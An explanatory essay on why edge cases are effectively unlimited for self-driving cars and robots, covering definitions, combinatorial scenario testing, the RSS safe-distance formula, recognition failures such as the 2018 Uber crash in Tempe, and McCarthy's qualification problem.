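# Why edge cases are effectively infinite for self-driving cars and robots, and why listing them does not solve the problem

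## What an edge case is and how the argument runs

An edge case is a situation that a self-driving car or robot may handle wrongly because its design or training data cover it poorly or not at all. A situation here includes everything that bears on what the machine should do, from the objects in view to the weather and local customs. The obvious remedy is for developers to list known edge cases and write a rule, a test or a set of training examples for each. Critics of that remedy hold that there will always be more. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) that the number of edge cases is infinite "for practical purposes". An essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks is an early statement of the same view. The robotaxi company Waymo, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026),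 also calls it "impossible to find every edge case on the road", so the dispute is over what follows from that.

### How a driving system handles a costume

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) shows simulated scenes that include a pedestrian in a T-rex costume, an elephant and a tornado. Waymo's engineers simulate such events because a fleet almost never records them in any quantity. They can also change the time of day or the weather in a scene with a written instruction.

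A driverless car has to sense the figure, recognize it, predict its movement and plan around it. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) explains that each sensor contributes something different. Cameras supply rich detail but work poorly in low light and glare. Lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects, gives precise three-dimensional shape in any lighting. Radar measures distance and speed reliably in bad weather, but in less detail. At dusk, the camera image of the costume may be murky while lidar gives a sharp outline of a tall shape with a tail.

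The software then has to interpret that shape. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, programmers of early systems chose what to record about each object, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. A similar record for a pedestrian is unlikely to have included an entry for a tail. Newer systems learn in training to describe each object with a string of numbers that captures whatever is useful for driving. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that nobody can "just enumerate a set of variables" sufficient for good driving.

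Predicting how an object will move depends on recognizing what it is. A person will probably keep walking toward the far curb, whereas a loose sheet of plastic will blow with the wind. Koopman, in *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), uses nearly the same example, a yellow, blobby thing that might be a person or a tarpaulin. The last step is planning, which chooses a path and a speed for the steering and brakes to carry out. Early mistakes carry through to later steps, so if the system has mistaken a person for a tarpaulin, a planner that works perfectly may still drive too close.

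Engineers used to build these steps as separate modules. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes how this changed at Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo started with many specialized models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turns green, and gradually moved to fewer, larger ones. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further, to end-to-end models, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands without a hand-built stage that has to label the figure in the street.

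Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's current design. A fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects. A slower vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, can reason about a scene as a whole. Both feed a third component, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car, and a separate layer checks that path. The vision-language model is meant for rare scenes. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. The car has room to pass, but the model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

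The design affects how engineers look for a failure. With separate components, they can check whether the dinosaur is on the list of detected objects. In a single network, they may not be able to trace the misreading to any one place. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios treats the question as open and points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favor Waymo's head start.

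### Training data and conditions of use

Most of the system's competence comes from training, whatever its design. The network receives a recorded moment of driving and outputs an action. The training procedure compares that action with what the driver in the recording did, then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that its next output is closer to the driver's action. If the network has several components, the procedure adjusts all of them, working backward from the output. Waymo also trains its software in simulation, using rewards and penalties for the software's own actions. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of human driving, and now has far more recordings from its driverless trips.

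These recordings are the training data, and the mix of situations they come from is the training distribution. Koopman imagines a fleet that collects data only on sunny days. Rain changes the camera images and the car's grip on the road, so a rainy day is out-of-distribution for that fleet's software. Generalization is correct behavior in situations that were not in the training data. Every trip requires some generalization, because no moment in traffic exactly repeats a recorded one.

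Developers also limit the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, such as places, hours, weather and speeds. These conditions are called its operational design domain. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a fixed area, by daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The dinosaur at dusk is outside that vehicle's domain. Under University of York guidance, a vehicle should detect when it is outside its domain and then reach a safe state by handing control to a human driver or bringing itself to a condition of minimal risk.

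Narrowing the domain removes many situations at once, which no list can do. But the domain is defined by broad conditions, not by details such as what pedestrians wear. At noon, the pedestrian in the dinosaur costume would be inside the domain, and the training data may still contain nothing similar. Designers choose the domain, but the training distribution depends on what the fleet happened to record, so many of the troublesome cases are situations that the domain includes and the data doesn't cover.

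### Three meanings of the term

In ordinary software engineering, an edge case is a value at the extreme of its range or at the boundary between two behaviors. Koskinen and Barnard (2021), collecting definitions for a workshop on automated driving, found "boundary case" given as a synonym. The British standards body BSI uses a similar definition in *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), where an edge case is a single parameter value that is rare but plausible, such as exceptionally low visibility. This definition suits systems with a modest number of named inputs, but it fits the dinosaur costume badly, because a costume is not an extreme value of anything a designer would have thought to measure.

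*Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines an edge case by the work it calls for rather than by the value. An edge case is a rare situation that still needs specific design attention if the vehicle is to handle it reasonably and safely. It is rare only in a relative sense, because it comes up often enough across a full fleet to be a problem, yet the design process has missed it. For example, pedestrians in costume are rare on most evenings but common on Halloween. Once engineers have identified and handled a situation, it is by definition no longer an edge case.

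By 2026 Koopman had dropped rarity from the definition. An edge case became anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however common it is in the world. High-visibility vests are common on building sites, but if a company avoids construction zones when collecting data, a worker in a vest is an edge case for its cars. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) applies the same definition to all physical AI, including household robots. The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2019 paper already counted light haze as an edge case when it makes a perception system fail, even though haze is common.

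The later definition is more useful for machines that learn, but I have two reservations. First, a definition has to mention the system's design as well as its training data, because a hand-written rule or an independent check on the planned path can cover a situation that the data lack. Second, Koopman also claims that any mistake by an autonomous vehicle, equipment defects aside, shows by definition that it met an edge case. Read literally, this makes "edge cases cause the failures" true whatever happens on the road. The statement is informative only if someone can judge from the data and the design whether a situation is covered, before knowing how the car behaved.

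### Corner cases and out-of-distribution inputs

A corner case is an unusual combination of conditions that are each ordinary. Koopman and colleagues give the example of an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway, each of which anyone designing a car for winter driving should expect. If the system can handle the combination without special design work, it is only a corner case. It becomes an edge case when the combination has an effect that the separate conditions do not, and nobody prepared the system for that effect. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably, so Rahmani and colleagues cover both in their survey.

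"Out-of-distribution" also overlaps with "edge case", as Koopman's road-surface examples show. If training data from dry days and wet days were plotted on a chart, they would form two clusters. A road that is still damp after rain falls between them. The software may arbitrarily treat the road as fully dry or fully wet, although a damp road may need its own response. A frozen road falls far from both clusters, and the data give no basis for any response. Both roads are out-of-distribution, and both are edge cases unless something else in the design covers them.

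A dry road with spilled oil on it is an edge case but is not out-of-distribution. The fleet set out to record dry roads, and a small share of them are slippery, so the oily road belongs to the training distribution but is too rare to have turned up in the sample. The usual advice to collect data in the missing conditions does not help much here, because no condition appears to be missing.

On all these accounts except the boundary-value one, whether a situation is an edge case depends on the system. The dinosaur may be an edge case for a company whose data contain no costumes, but not for one that has trained on thousands of simulated costumes and confirmed that its cars yield to them. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. A system trained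 on both might have had no trouble. Koopman and colleagues add that season, location, the test plan and chance influence which cases remain after normal design work. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) allows experts to describe such cases or the limits of a particular method to define them. A list drawn up for one vehicle is therefore only partly useful for another, and retraining can make it out of date for the same vehicle.

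### What "effectively infinite" claims

Edge cases are "effectively infinite" in the sense that no feasible amount of collecting and testing can cover all the ones that matter. This is not a claim of proven mathematical infinity. A digital camera can produce only finitely many different images, but there are still far too many to go through. A case matters if it calls for different behavior or might cause the system to make a mistake. Slight variations in car color, for example, don't matter as long as the software treats them all alike.

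Waymo makes the narrower claim that it is impossible to find every edge case on the road, and gives this as a reason to look for them in simulation. Koopman replies in the 2020 post that engineers still have to know what to put into the simulator.

With the terms fixed, the argument has four premises.

1. Situations cannot be exhausted. Ordinary conditions combine, quantities such as speed vary continuously, and the world keeps producing new objects and customs.
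2. Rare situations are together frequent enough to matter. They form a heavy tail, a pattern in which very many kinds of event are each rare but make up a large share of the total.
3. Correct handling of the listed cases does not by itself secure correct handling of the unlisted ones.
4. The repair of a listed case can fail, or can damage the handling of another, as in catastrophic forgetting, where later training erases something a network had learned.

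The conclusion is that listing alone does not give safety.

The first premise matters only if the second is also true. If the situations left off the list almost never occurred, a company could ignore them. Koopman himself says the safety question is whether developers can catch enough cases, not all of them, for the remaining risk to be tolerable. The third premise, that work on known cases does not automatically carry over to similar unknown ones, is the most important to the argument. The conclusion would hold without the fourth, which is that a repair does not always leave the list of solved cases longer. Koopman suspects that end-to-end training makes bad behavior harder to correct, but he presents this as speculation.

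The conclusion also leaves open that listing edge cases is necessary, and that something added to the list could make a machine safe. Koopman argues for one such addition, remote assistance, in which people at a distance answer queries that a vehicle sends when its software is uncertain.

The main objection is to the third premise, because a learner that generalizes can master infinitely many cases from finitely many examples. A child who has practiced a few hundred sums, for example, can add numbers they have never seen before. If driving software generalizes in this way, the number of unlisted situations is a poor guide to how many of them it will get wrong.

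## How combinations and continuous quantities multiply situations

One argument that situations cannot be exhausted is based on multiplication. To test how a car reacts to a crossing pedestrian, a developer has to choose the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, the distance between them, the light level and much else, and each choice multiplies the number of possible tests. That reasoning is correct, but for safety, the number that matters is how many of those tests could turn out differently from tests with similar values.

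### From a description to exact values

Engineers describe a driving test at three levels of detail, which *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) named functional, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a description in words. The paper's example is a car following a truck around a curve, in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. A logical scenario turns the words into quantities, such as the lane width, the curve radius and the positions of the two vehicles, and gives each one a range. It can also include conditions that link the quantities, such as requiring the truck to be ahead of the car. A concrete scenario has one exact value for every quantity. Only a concrete scenario can run as a test, because a simulator has to place the truck at an exact position.

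Since the ranges are continuous, one logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones. For example, a speed between 13 and 14 meters per second (m/s) could be 13.5, 13.25, 13.125 and so on. Menzel and colleagues also kept their example small on purpose. A realistic truck has separate ranges for its dimensions, weight and engine power.

For a pedestrian crossing, the functional scenario might be "a pedestrian steps off the curb in front of the car". A short list of factors could include the car's speed and distance, the pedestrian's speed, direction and height, the brightness of the clothing, the daylight, the rain, the grip of the road and the gap to the car behind. If each of these ten factors has ten values, there are 10¹⁰ concrete scenarios, which would take about 317 years to test at one per second. A thousand simulators running in parallel would finish in about four months, which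 is feasible for a rich company. With twenty factors there are 10²⁰ scenarios, and the same simulators would need about three billion years.

Ten values per factor is also coarse. If the car's speed ranges from 0 to 20 m/s, ten evenly spaced test speeds are more than 2 m/s apart. If engineers scale every factor to run from 0 to 1 and space the tested values a distance e apart, each factor has about 1/e values. A grid over d factors then has about (1/e)ᵈ points, so the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of factors. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of tests by 2ᵈ, which is 1,024 for ten factors. Testing would then take about 325,000 years instead of 317, and the gaps would be half as wide but still contain infinitely many untested values.

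Engineers can still draw conclusions about the untested values between grid points if they know a limit on how fast the outcome changes. Suppose the car stops 3 meters short of the pedestrian in one test, and engineers know that this margin changes by at most 2 meters for every 1 m/s of speed. The car will then also stop in time at any speed within 1.5 m/s of the tested one, so a handful of tests covers the whole range. The difficulty comes from the number of factors and from outcomes that can change suddenly, more than from the infinite number of possible speeds.

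### Neighboring cases and abrupt switches

An engineer may object that 13.4 and 13.5 m/s don't need separate tests because both speeds call for the same braking. On this view, tests need to cover only the different behaviors, which are far fewer than the different situations. Standard practice therefore divides each range into equivalence classes, intervals within which engineers expect the same result, and tests a few values from each. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a current version, with tests at both ends of each interval and for combinations of two or three factors. It also recommends using relations that always hold, for example that a road with less grip is never less demanding.

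Small differences in a continuous quantity such as speed usually don't affect what a car should do, but near some values they change the correct action. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 meters ahead and the car responds after half a second, then brakes at 8 m/s². At a speed of v m/s, it needs 0.5v + v²/16 meters to stop. From 14 m/s it stops in 19.25 meters, so braking is enough. From 15 m/s it needs 21.6 meters, so it also has to swerve if the next lane is free. The correct action changes at about 14.3 m/s, and this threshold depends on the road's grip and the distance to the pedestrian.

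Engineers could concentrate their tests near the points where the correct action changes, but many tests could remain. With ten factors, these points can form a nine-dimensional surface. On a grid with ten values per factor, the surface passes through roughly 10⁹ cells, which would take about 32 years to test at one cell a second. The number of tests drops sharply only if the change in correct action depends on few of the ten factors, or if engineers know the shape of the surface.

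Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, analyzed a common kind of traffic conflict in which a car must either go or wait when another vehicle with priority approaches its path. A third vehicle stands still beyond the point where the paths meet. Going is safe if the car can reach that point before the approaching vehicle and can then stop behind the stationary one. From the car's acceleration and braking, the researchers calculated the shortest distances to the other two vehicles at which going is safe. Longer distances make the task easier, so one test at the shortest distances would cover a whole continuous region if the autopilot is what the researchers call rational, meaning that if it passes a hard case, it also passes the easier ones. They also show that tests at a few starting speeds can cover all the speeds in between if the car's braking and acceleration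 vary with speed in a regular way.

The researchers then tested eight openly available autopilots in simulation, four built from modules and four end-to-end. Each made unsafe decisions around the switch from waiting to going, in at least two of the four kinds of traffic situation tested. Transfuser, an end-to-end model, had the worst result, failing this way in 71.5 percent of test cases at intersections with yield signs. Because the researchers concentrated their tests around the hardest cases, these percentages cannot be used to estimate accident rates on the road, but they do confirm that engineers should look at the switch first.

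Failures away from the switch are stronger evidence against the objection. Five of the eight autopilots passed a hard test and then failed an easier one. All four end-to-end models did this, in 1.7 to 7.3 percent of cases in the situations where the problem appeared. Apollo was the only modular system that did, in 3.9 percent of lane-change tests. Irrelevant details also changed what the cars did. The end-to-end model LMDrive merged ahead of a vehicle that was 35 meters from the merge point. When the researchers added a second vehicle behind it, 45 meters from the merge point, LMDrive waited. Waiting was safe, but the added vehicle gave LMDrive no reason to wait.

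Even from the same speed, a system did not always brake the same way. In one run, Apollo slowed through 27.5 m/s while braking from 30 m/s. When a new run started at 27.5 m/s, Apollo needed 26 meters more to stop than it had from that speed in the first run. For Autoware, another modular system, the difference was 22 meters. The Carla simulator's built-in autopilot crashed when it started from a position and speed that it had passed through safely a moment into an earlier run. A car's behavior can thus depend on how it reached a situation as well as on the situation itself, and equivalence classes based on speeds and distances do not capture that history.

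Commercial systems may behave more regularly than these eight, but the results mean that engineers have to show for each system that neighboring cases turn out alike. Li and colleagues think developers could design a modular autopilot to have this property, but find it hard to see how anyone could guarantee it for an end-to-end model.

### Failures that need only a few factors

Another reply is that although twenty factors can matter, only a few of them matter at once. Most of the evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger a software failure. They analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and server software.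 Most failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that the same pattern has since appeared in thousands of failure reports.

If no failure depends on more than six factors, engineers can skip most of the 10²⁰ combinations. They need a set of tests, called a covering array, in which every combination of values for any six factors appears at least once. The covering array below covers every pair instead, for three factors with two values each.

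| Test | Light | Road | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | walking |
| 2 | day | wet | running |
| 3 | night | dry | running |
| 4 | night | wet | walking |

Any two columns of the table contain all four possible pairs. Each test covers three pairs at once, so four tests are enough, compared with eight in a complete list. These tests would miss a failure that occurs only when someone runs across a wet road at night, because it takes three conditions.

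The reduction in tests grows with the number of factors. Any six ten-valued factors have 10⁶ combinations of values, and a single test can include only one of them, so the array needs at least 10⁶ tests, or just under twelve days at one test a second. There are 38,760 ways to choose six factors out of twenty, and every test covers one combination for each choice. This is why the total can stay far below 10²⁰, the number of combinations of all twenty factors. A real array is larger than the minimum. For four-way combinations of the same twenty factors, Kuhn and colleagues give a minimum of 10,000 tests and a practical figure of about 20,000.

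According to NIST, the number of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of factors, v the number of values for each and t the number of factors that interact. Going from 20 factors to 100 raises the number of tests by only about half. Adding values raises it much more. With six interacting factors, using twenty values per factor instead of ten would multiply the number of tests by 64. NIST advises testers to stay below about ten values per factor.

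Some evidence suggests that the same rule holds for driving software, in which case the 10²⁰ is a poor measure of the work involved. Slides from NIST (2023) include a driving failure in which three factors, the car's angle, the rain and the direction of the sun, caused sensors to miss signs, lane markings and pedestrians. NIST also cites a 2023 comparison by Klück, Li, Tao and Wotawa, in which testing three-way combinations exposed every type of fault on the researchers' list for automated driving. Random testing and search-based testing did not do so in every experiment. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) calls combinatorial testing a cornerstone technique for generating driving tests.

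But a covering array can only combine factors that somebody has named. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) presents a vocabulary for describing unusual driving scenarios to a simulator. It has 100 classes of things and 97 kinds of property. One class is a catch-all for objects that fit nowhere else, but a designer still has to think of the object and supply a three-dimensional model of it. In the pedestrian example, clothing is a brightness value between 0 and 1, so no array over those ten factors would contain a dinosaur costume.

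*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that engineers also have to reduce continuous quantities to a small number of values before they can build the array. Kuhn and colleagues call the method "pseudoexhaustive" for such quantities because it assumes that all values in an interval give the same result. Five of the eight autopilots that Li and colleagues tested behaved too erratically for that assumption to be safe. One remedy in the survey of generative methods is to draw exact values at random from each interval, often weighted by how frequent they are in real traffic. Random draws spread the tests out, but weighting them by frequency makes rare values the least likely to be tested.

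The finding about six factors comes from conventional software and might not carry over to neural networks. NIST gives the example of a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. Programmers write conditions like this one, and they seldom put many variables into a single condition. A network that processes a camera image contains no such list of conditions, and its output can depend on thousands of pixels together. Kuhn and colleagues also warned that the method may work less well for software that runs in real time or depends on sequences of events, and driving software does both.

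In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) studied how accurate neural networks are when an input is altered in several ways at once, for example when an image is blurred, brightened and enlarged. Three alterations at six levels of severity each, counting zero, give 216 combinations. The team ran only the tests with one or two alterations and trained a second model to predict how often the network would be right under three or four. Across five image and language tasks, its estimates of overall accuracy were off by less than 7 percent, and the method needed 60 to 80 percent fewer runs of the network.

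So for these networks, pairs of alterations reveal a good deal about larger combinations, but only on average, across many images and combinations. Arif and colleagues give the example of a lane detector that might cope with fog and with motion blur separately but fail when both are present. The average can easily be accurate to within 7 percent even if one such combination causes a failure, and that failure could lead to a crash on the road.

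Engineers cannot tell from any of these methods when they have tested enough. Menzel and colleagues raised this problem in 2018 for equivalence classes, boundary values and combinations, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the same gap in its review of the field.

### One formula for a continuous range

A mathematical proof can cover every value in a range without a grid. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of formulas for careful driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The simplest gives the distance a car should keep from the car ahead in its lane.

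The derivation assumes the worst case that a careful driver should expect. The lead car, moving at speed w, suddenly brakes at its maximum rate B. The following car, moving at speed v, takes time t to respond, during which it may still accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, which is lower than B.

During the response time the following car covers at most vt + ½at² meters and reaches a speed of v + at. A car that brakes steadily from a speed u at a rate r travels u²/2r meters before it stops. The following car therefore needs another (v + at)²/2b meters, while the lead car stops after w²/2B. The safe distance is the difference between the two cars' total paths:

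d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − w²/2B

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the points where the cars stop is enough because the lead car brakes harder. After the two speeds become equal, the lead car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both cars stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

Suppose both cars are moving at 20 m/s (72 kilometers per hour). The following car takes half a second to respond, during which it may accelerate at 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The following car can travel 10.4 meters while it responds, reaching 21.5 m/s, and another 57.8 meters while it brakes. The lead car can stop in 25 meters, so the safe distance is about 43 meters.

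The same formula holds at 20.1 m/s and every other speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that responds this way whenever the gap becomes unsafe will never hit the car ahead, as long as the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expressed the model in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proved that no collisions occur along the direction of the lane.

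RSS also reduces the number of combinations. The car calculates a limit on its own acceleration for each vehicle around it and follows the strictest one, so twenty vehicles require twenty calculations rather than a test of every possible arrangement. The formulas apply however the rest of the software works, so a separate check on the planned path could enforce them even on a network whose output changes abruptly between similar inputs. The argument from continuous quantities therefore does not hold for the spacing of cars in a lane.

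The guarantee holds only if the numbers that go into it are right. One of them is how hard the car ahead can brake, which the software in the following car has no way to determine. To be certain, it would have to assume that the car ahead could stop instantly, and the safe distance would rise from 43 meters to 68. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set reasonable values, and they allow different ones for wet or icy roads. But the software then has to recognize the road surface, and a patch of spilled oil can look like ordinary dry road. If the following car can brake at only 2 m/s² while the car ahead still has full grip, the safe distance is about 101 meters, and a car following at 43 meters may hit the one in front.

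The formula also works only if the software has detected the other road user and measured its distance and speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors as a separate problem, which they propose to handle with redundant sensors and checks against about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. RSS also has rules for pedestrians, but the car can apply them only to people its software has recognized as pedestrians.

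## Costumes, new objects and meanings that depend on context

The previous section covered known factors that have too many combinations to test. A separate claim is that nobody can name all the factors in advance, even if only a few matter at once. If so, faster simulators don't solve the problem, because nobody will have written tests for the factors they missed.

### Unfamiliar appearances

In October 2015 Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, invited employees to bring their children to its headquarters in Halloween costumes. *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* (Korosec, 2015) reports that the children stood around parked cars to give the sensors and software extra practice. *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children* (IndustryWeek, 2015) describes costumes including a papier-mâché planet Jupiter with legs and a Minecraft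 character made of painted cardboard boxes.

Software that learns a category of "child" broad enough to include costumes nobody wore to the party would be more useful than a list of costumes, because children would wear something else the next year and a whole fleet would encounter the new costumes on the same night. Google's cars drive more cautiously near children, "costumed or not", because children may dart into the road or disappear behind parked cars. That rule covers any costume, provided the software still detects the child wearing it. Children standing around a parked car are an easier test of that detection than a child running across a street at dusk.

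An early perception system had trouble with people in yellow clothing because it had learned too narrow a category of person. According to Koopman, fair-weather data without yellow raincoats can lead a system to treat anything yellow as a road sign, which is a good guess within such data. No engineer chose this rule, so a review of the rules would not reveal it, and neither would tests that varied the rain, light and walking speed but not the coat color.

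Engineers can also build in an assumption without noticing it. One way to estimate distance from a camera image is to find the point where an object touches the road. *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* includes a story about a test car in Australia whose software assumed that animals' feet are on the ground, an assumption that failed with kangaroos. If the camera is 1.5 meters above the road and a kangaroo is 20 meters away with its feet half a meter up in mid-hop, the line from the camera past its feet meets the road at 30 meters. The estimate would therefore swing between 20 and 30 meters with every hop.

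*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a similar failure with an articulated bus, which has a pivot in the middle. A robotaxi's sensors detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software followed the front half and ignored the back half, and the robotaxi drove into it. Articulated buses are ordinary city traffic, but a test plan could have included one only if somebody had realized that a bending bus might confuse the tracker.

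### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's output second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and used the category to predict where the object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" as stationary. It did not assume by default that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross, but it could predict a crossing from her movement if it continuously classified her as a pedestrian. It also used the object's earlier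 positions to make predictions, but discarded them whenever the category changed.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
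| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | along the car's own lane, in its way |

The software planned to steer around her to the right 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds there was no longer room. It then held back from braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the operator to take over in a real emergency. By the end of that second, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car sounded an alert, began a plan to slow down gradually, and hit her at 39 miles per hour.

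A person pushing a bicycle has a pedestrian's legs and a bicycle's wheels, so none of the four categories fits well. Switching between them was harmful because the software used the category to predict the woman's path and erased the record of her movement at each switch. The sensors tracked her for 5.6 seconds as she walked across the road, but after a switch the software usually predicted that she would stand still. When a category lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would move along a lane.

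The car had enough time to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it was about 50 meters from her and needed about 42 meters to stop within Uber's own braking limits. Predicting her path from her last few positions would have given the car enough time to brake, however the software classified her.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changes. This fix doesn't add a new case to a list, and it should help equally with someone pushing a wheelchair or a shopping cart. Uber also made the software account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, phased out the one-second delay and allowed the car to brake hard to soften an impact.

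The crash is weaker evidence that some factors cannot be named beforehand, because Uber knew that people crossed in mid-block and had left this out of the software. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met people crossing in mid-block, and their training covered jaywalkers. The software was also not the only cause. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it also faulted Uber's safety culture. Uber had switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations in Volvo's simulations, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly.

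### One sign with several meanings

Software can recognize every object correctly and still get the meaning of a scene wrong. In Koopman's example, a pedestrian is resting a hand on the fixed post of a stop sign, and the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole instead, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which are in any reasonable training set.

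Near a school, whether a stop sign applies often depends on context. A crossing guard's paddle means stop when the guard holds it out, but not when it hangs at the guard's side. The sign on a school bus applies when it is extended but not when it is folded back, and Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken the school-bus rules for which this distinction matters. If a student has a stop sign printed on a T-shirt or backpack, the car should ignore the sign and treat the student as a pedestrian. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) mentions a similar case, in which a self-driving car encounters traffic lights that are only cargo on a trailer.

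An engineer could treat this as another problem of combinations by adding a factor for how the sign is mounted, with a value for each of these cases. That works for the cases Koopman has thought of. But the paddle also needs a factor for the position of an arm, and the trailer needs one for whether a signal is in use or in transit. Each new case can add a factor as well as a value, and somebody has to think of the case first.

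Each clue is also unreliable on its own. A high-visibility vest suggests a road worker, but the worker may not be wearing one, and the construction site may be out of sight around a corner. A detailed map can show where the permanent signs are, unless it is out of date or the car doesn't have one.

### Honking, gestures and breaking the rules

Other people's intentions and authority are even harder to turn into factors. Brooks, in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, takes his examples from his neighborhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where parked cars line both sides of narrow one-way streets. When a vehicle stops there, nobody can pass, and the driver behind has to decide whether to honk. A gentle honk usually works on someone who is texting. It is rude if the person ahead is helping a frail passenger into a car, and pointless if a delivery driver has gone inside for a signature. A garbage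 truck will stop again every few yards, so it is best to turn off at the next side street, whereas a delivery truck will probably drive on for a while. A system that records only positions and speeds would represent each of these cases as a stationary vehicle in a narrow street.

Brooks reached a T-junction and found that construction had closed the street he needed to turn into. Every way out led the wrong way down a one-way street, so his only legal choice was to stay there. He broke the rule and drove out the wrong way. Empty cars that never break a traffic rule would get stuck there one after another.

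Police officers can also suspend the rules. A car should obey an officer who waves it through a red light or directs it onto the sidewalk, but not a delivery driver or teenager who makes the same gesture. The software therefore has to judge who is gesturing as well as what the gesture means, and it has to recognize an officer even in rain gear. Local custom can change the rules too. Koopman mentions the "Pittsburgh Left", in which the first driver waiting to turn left goes ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green.

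A reader named Brad objected in the comments on Brooks's essay that developers would list such cases. He said they put every strange event into a simulator, test a thousand variants of it, and leave the rest to people in a control center. Brooks replied that all these problems would be solved in time and that he was disputing only how soon. His essay is therefore good evidence that such cases are numerous and differ between neighborhoods, but not that they can never run out. Brad accepted that the number of problem situations would not fall to zero and might level off as new things arise, but he disputed that this would prevent companies from deploying the cars.

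### Why the conditions cannot all be written down

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the difficulty of listing every exception the qualification problem. His paper *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of a rule for when someone can cross a river in a rowboat. The rule starts with the conditions that the oars and rowlocks are present, are unbroken and fit each other. Adding more conditions would make the rule almost impossible to apply, and people could still think of others it lacked.

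His remedy was a default rule that a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it. The program assumes that nothing does unless its facts imply otherwise. Adding the fact that the boat leaks cancels the conclusion that it will get across. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this kind of reasoning, because under its rules an extra fact never cancels a conclusion.

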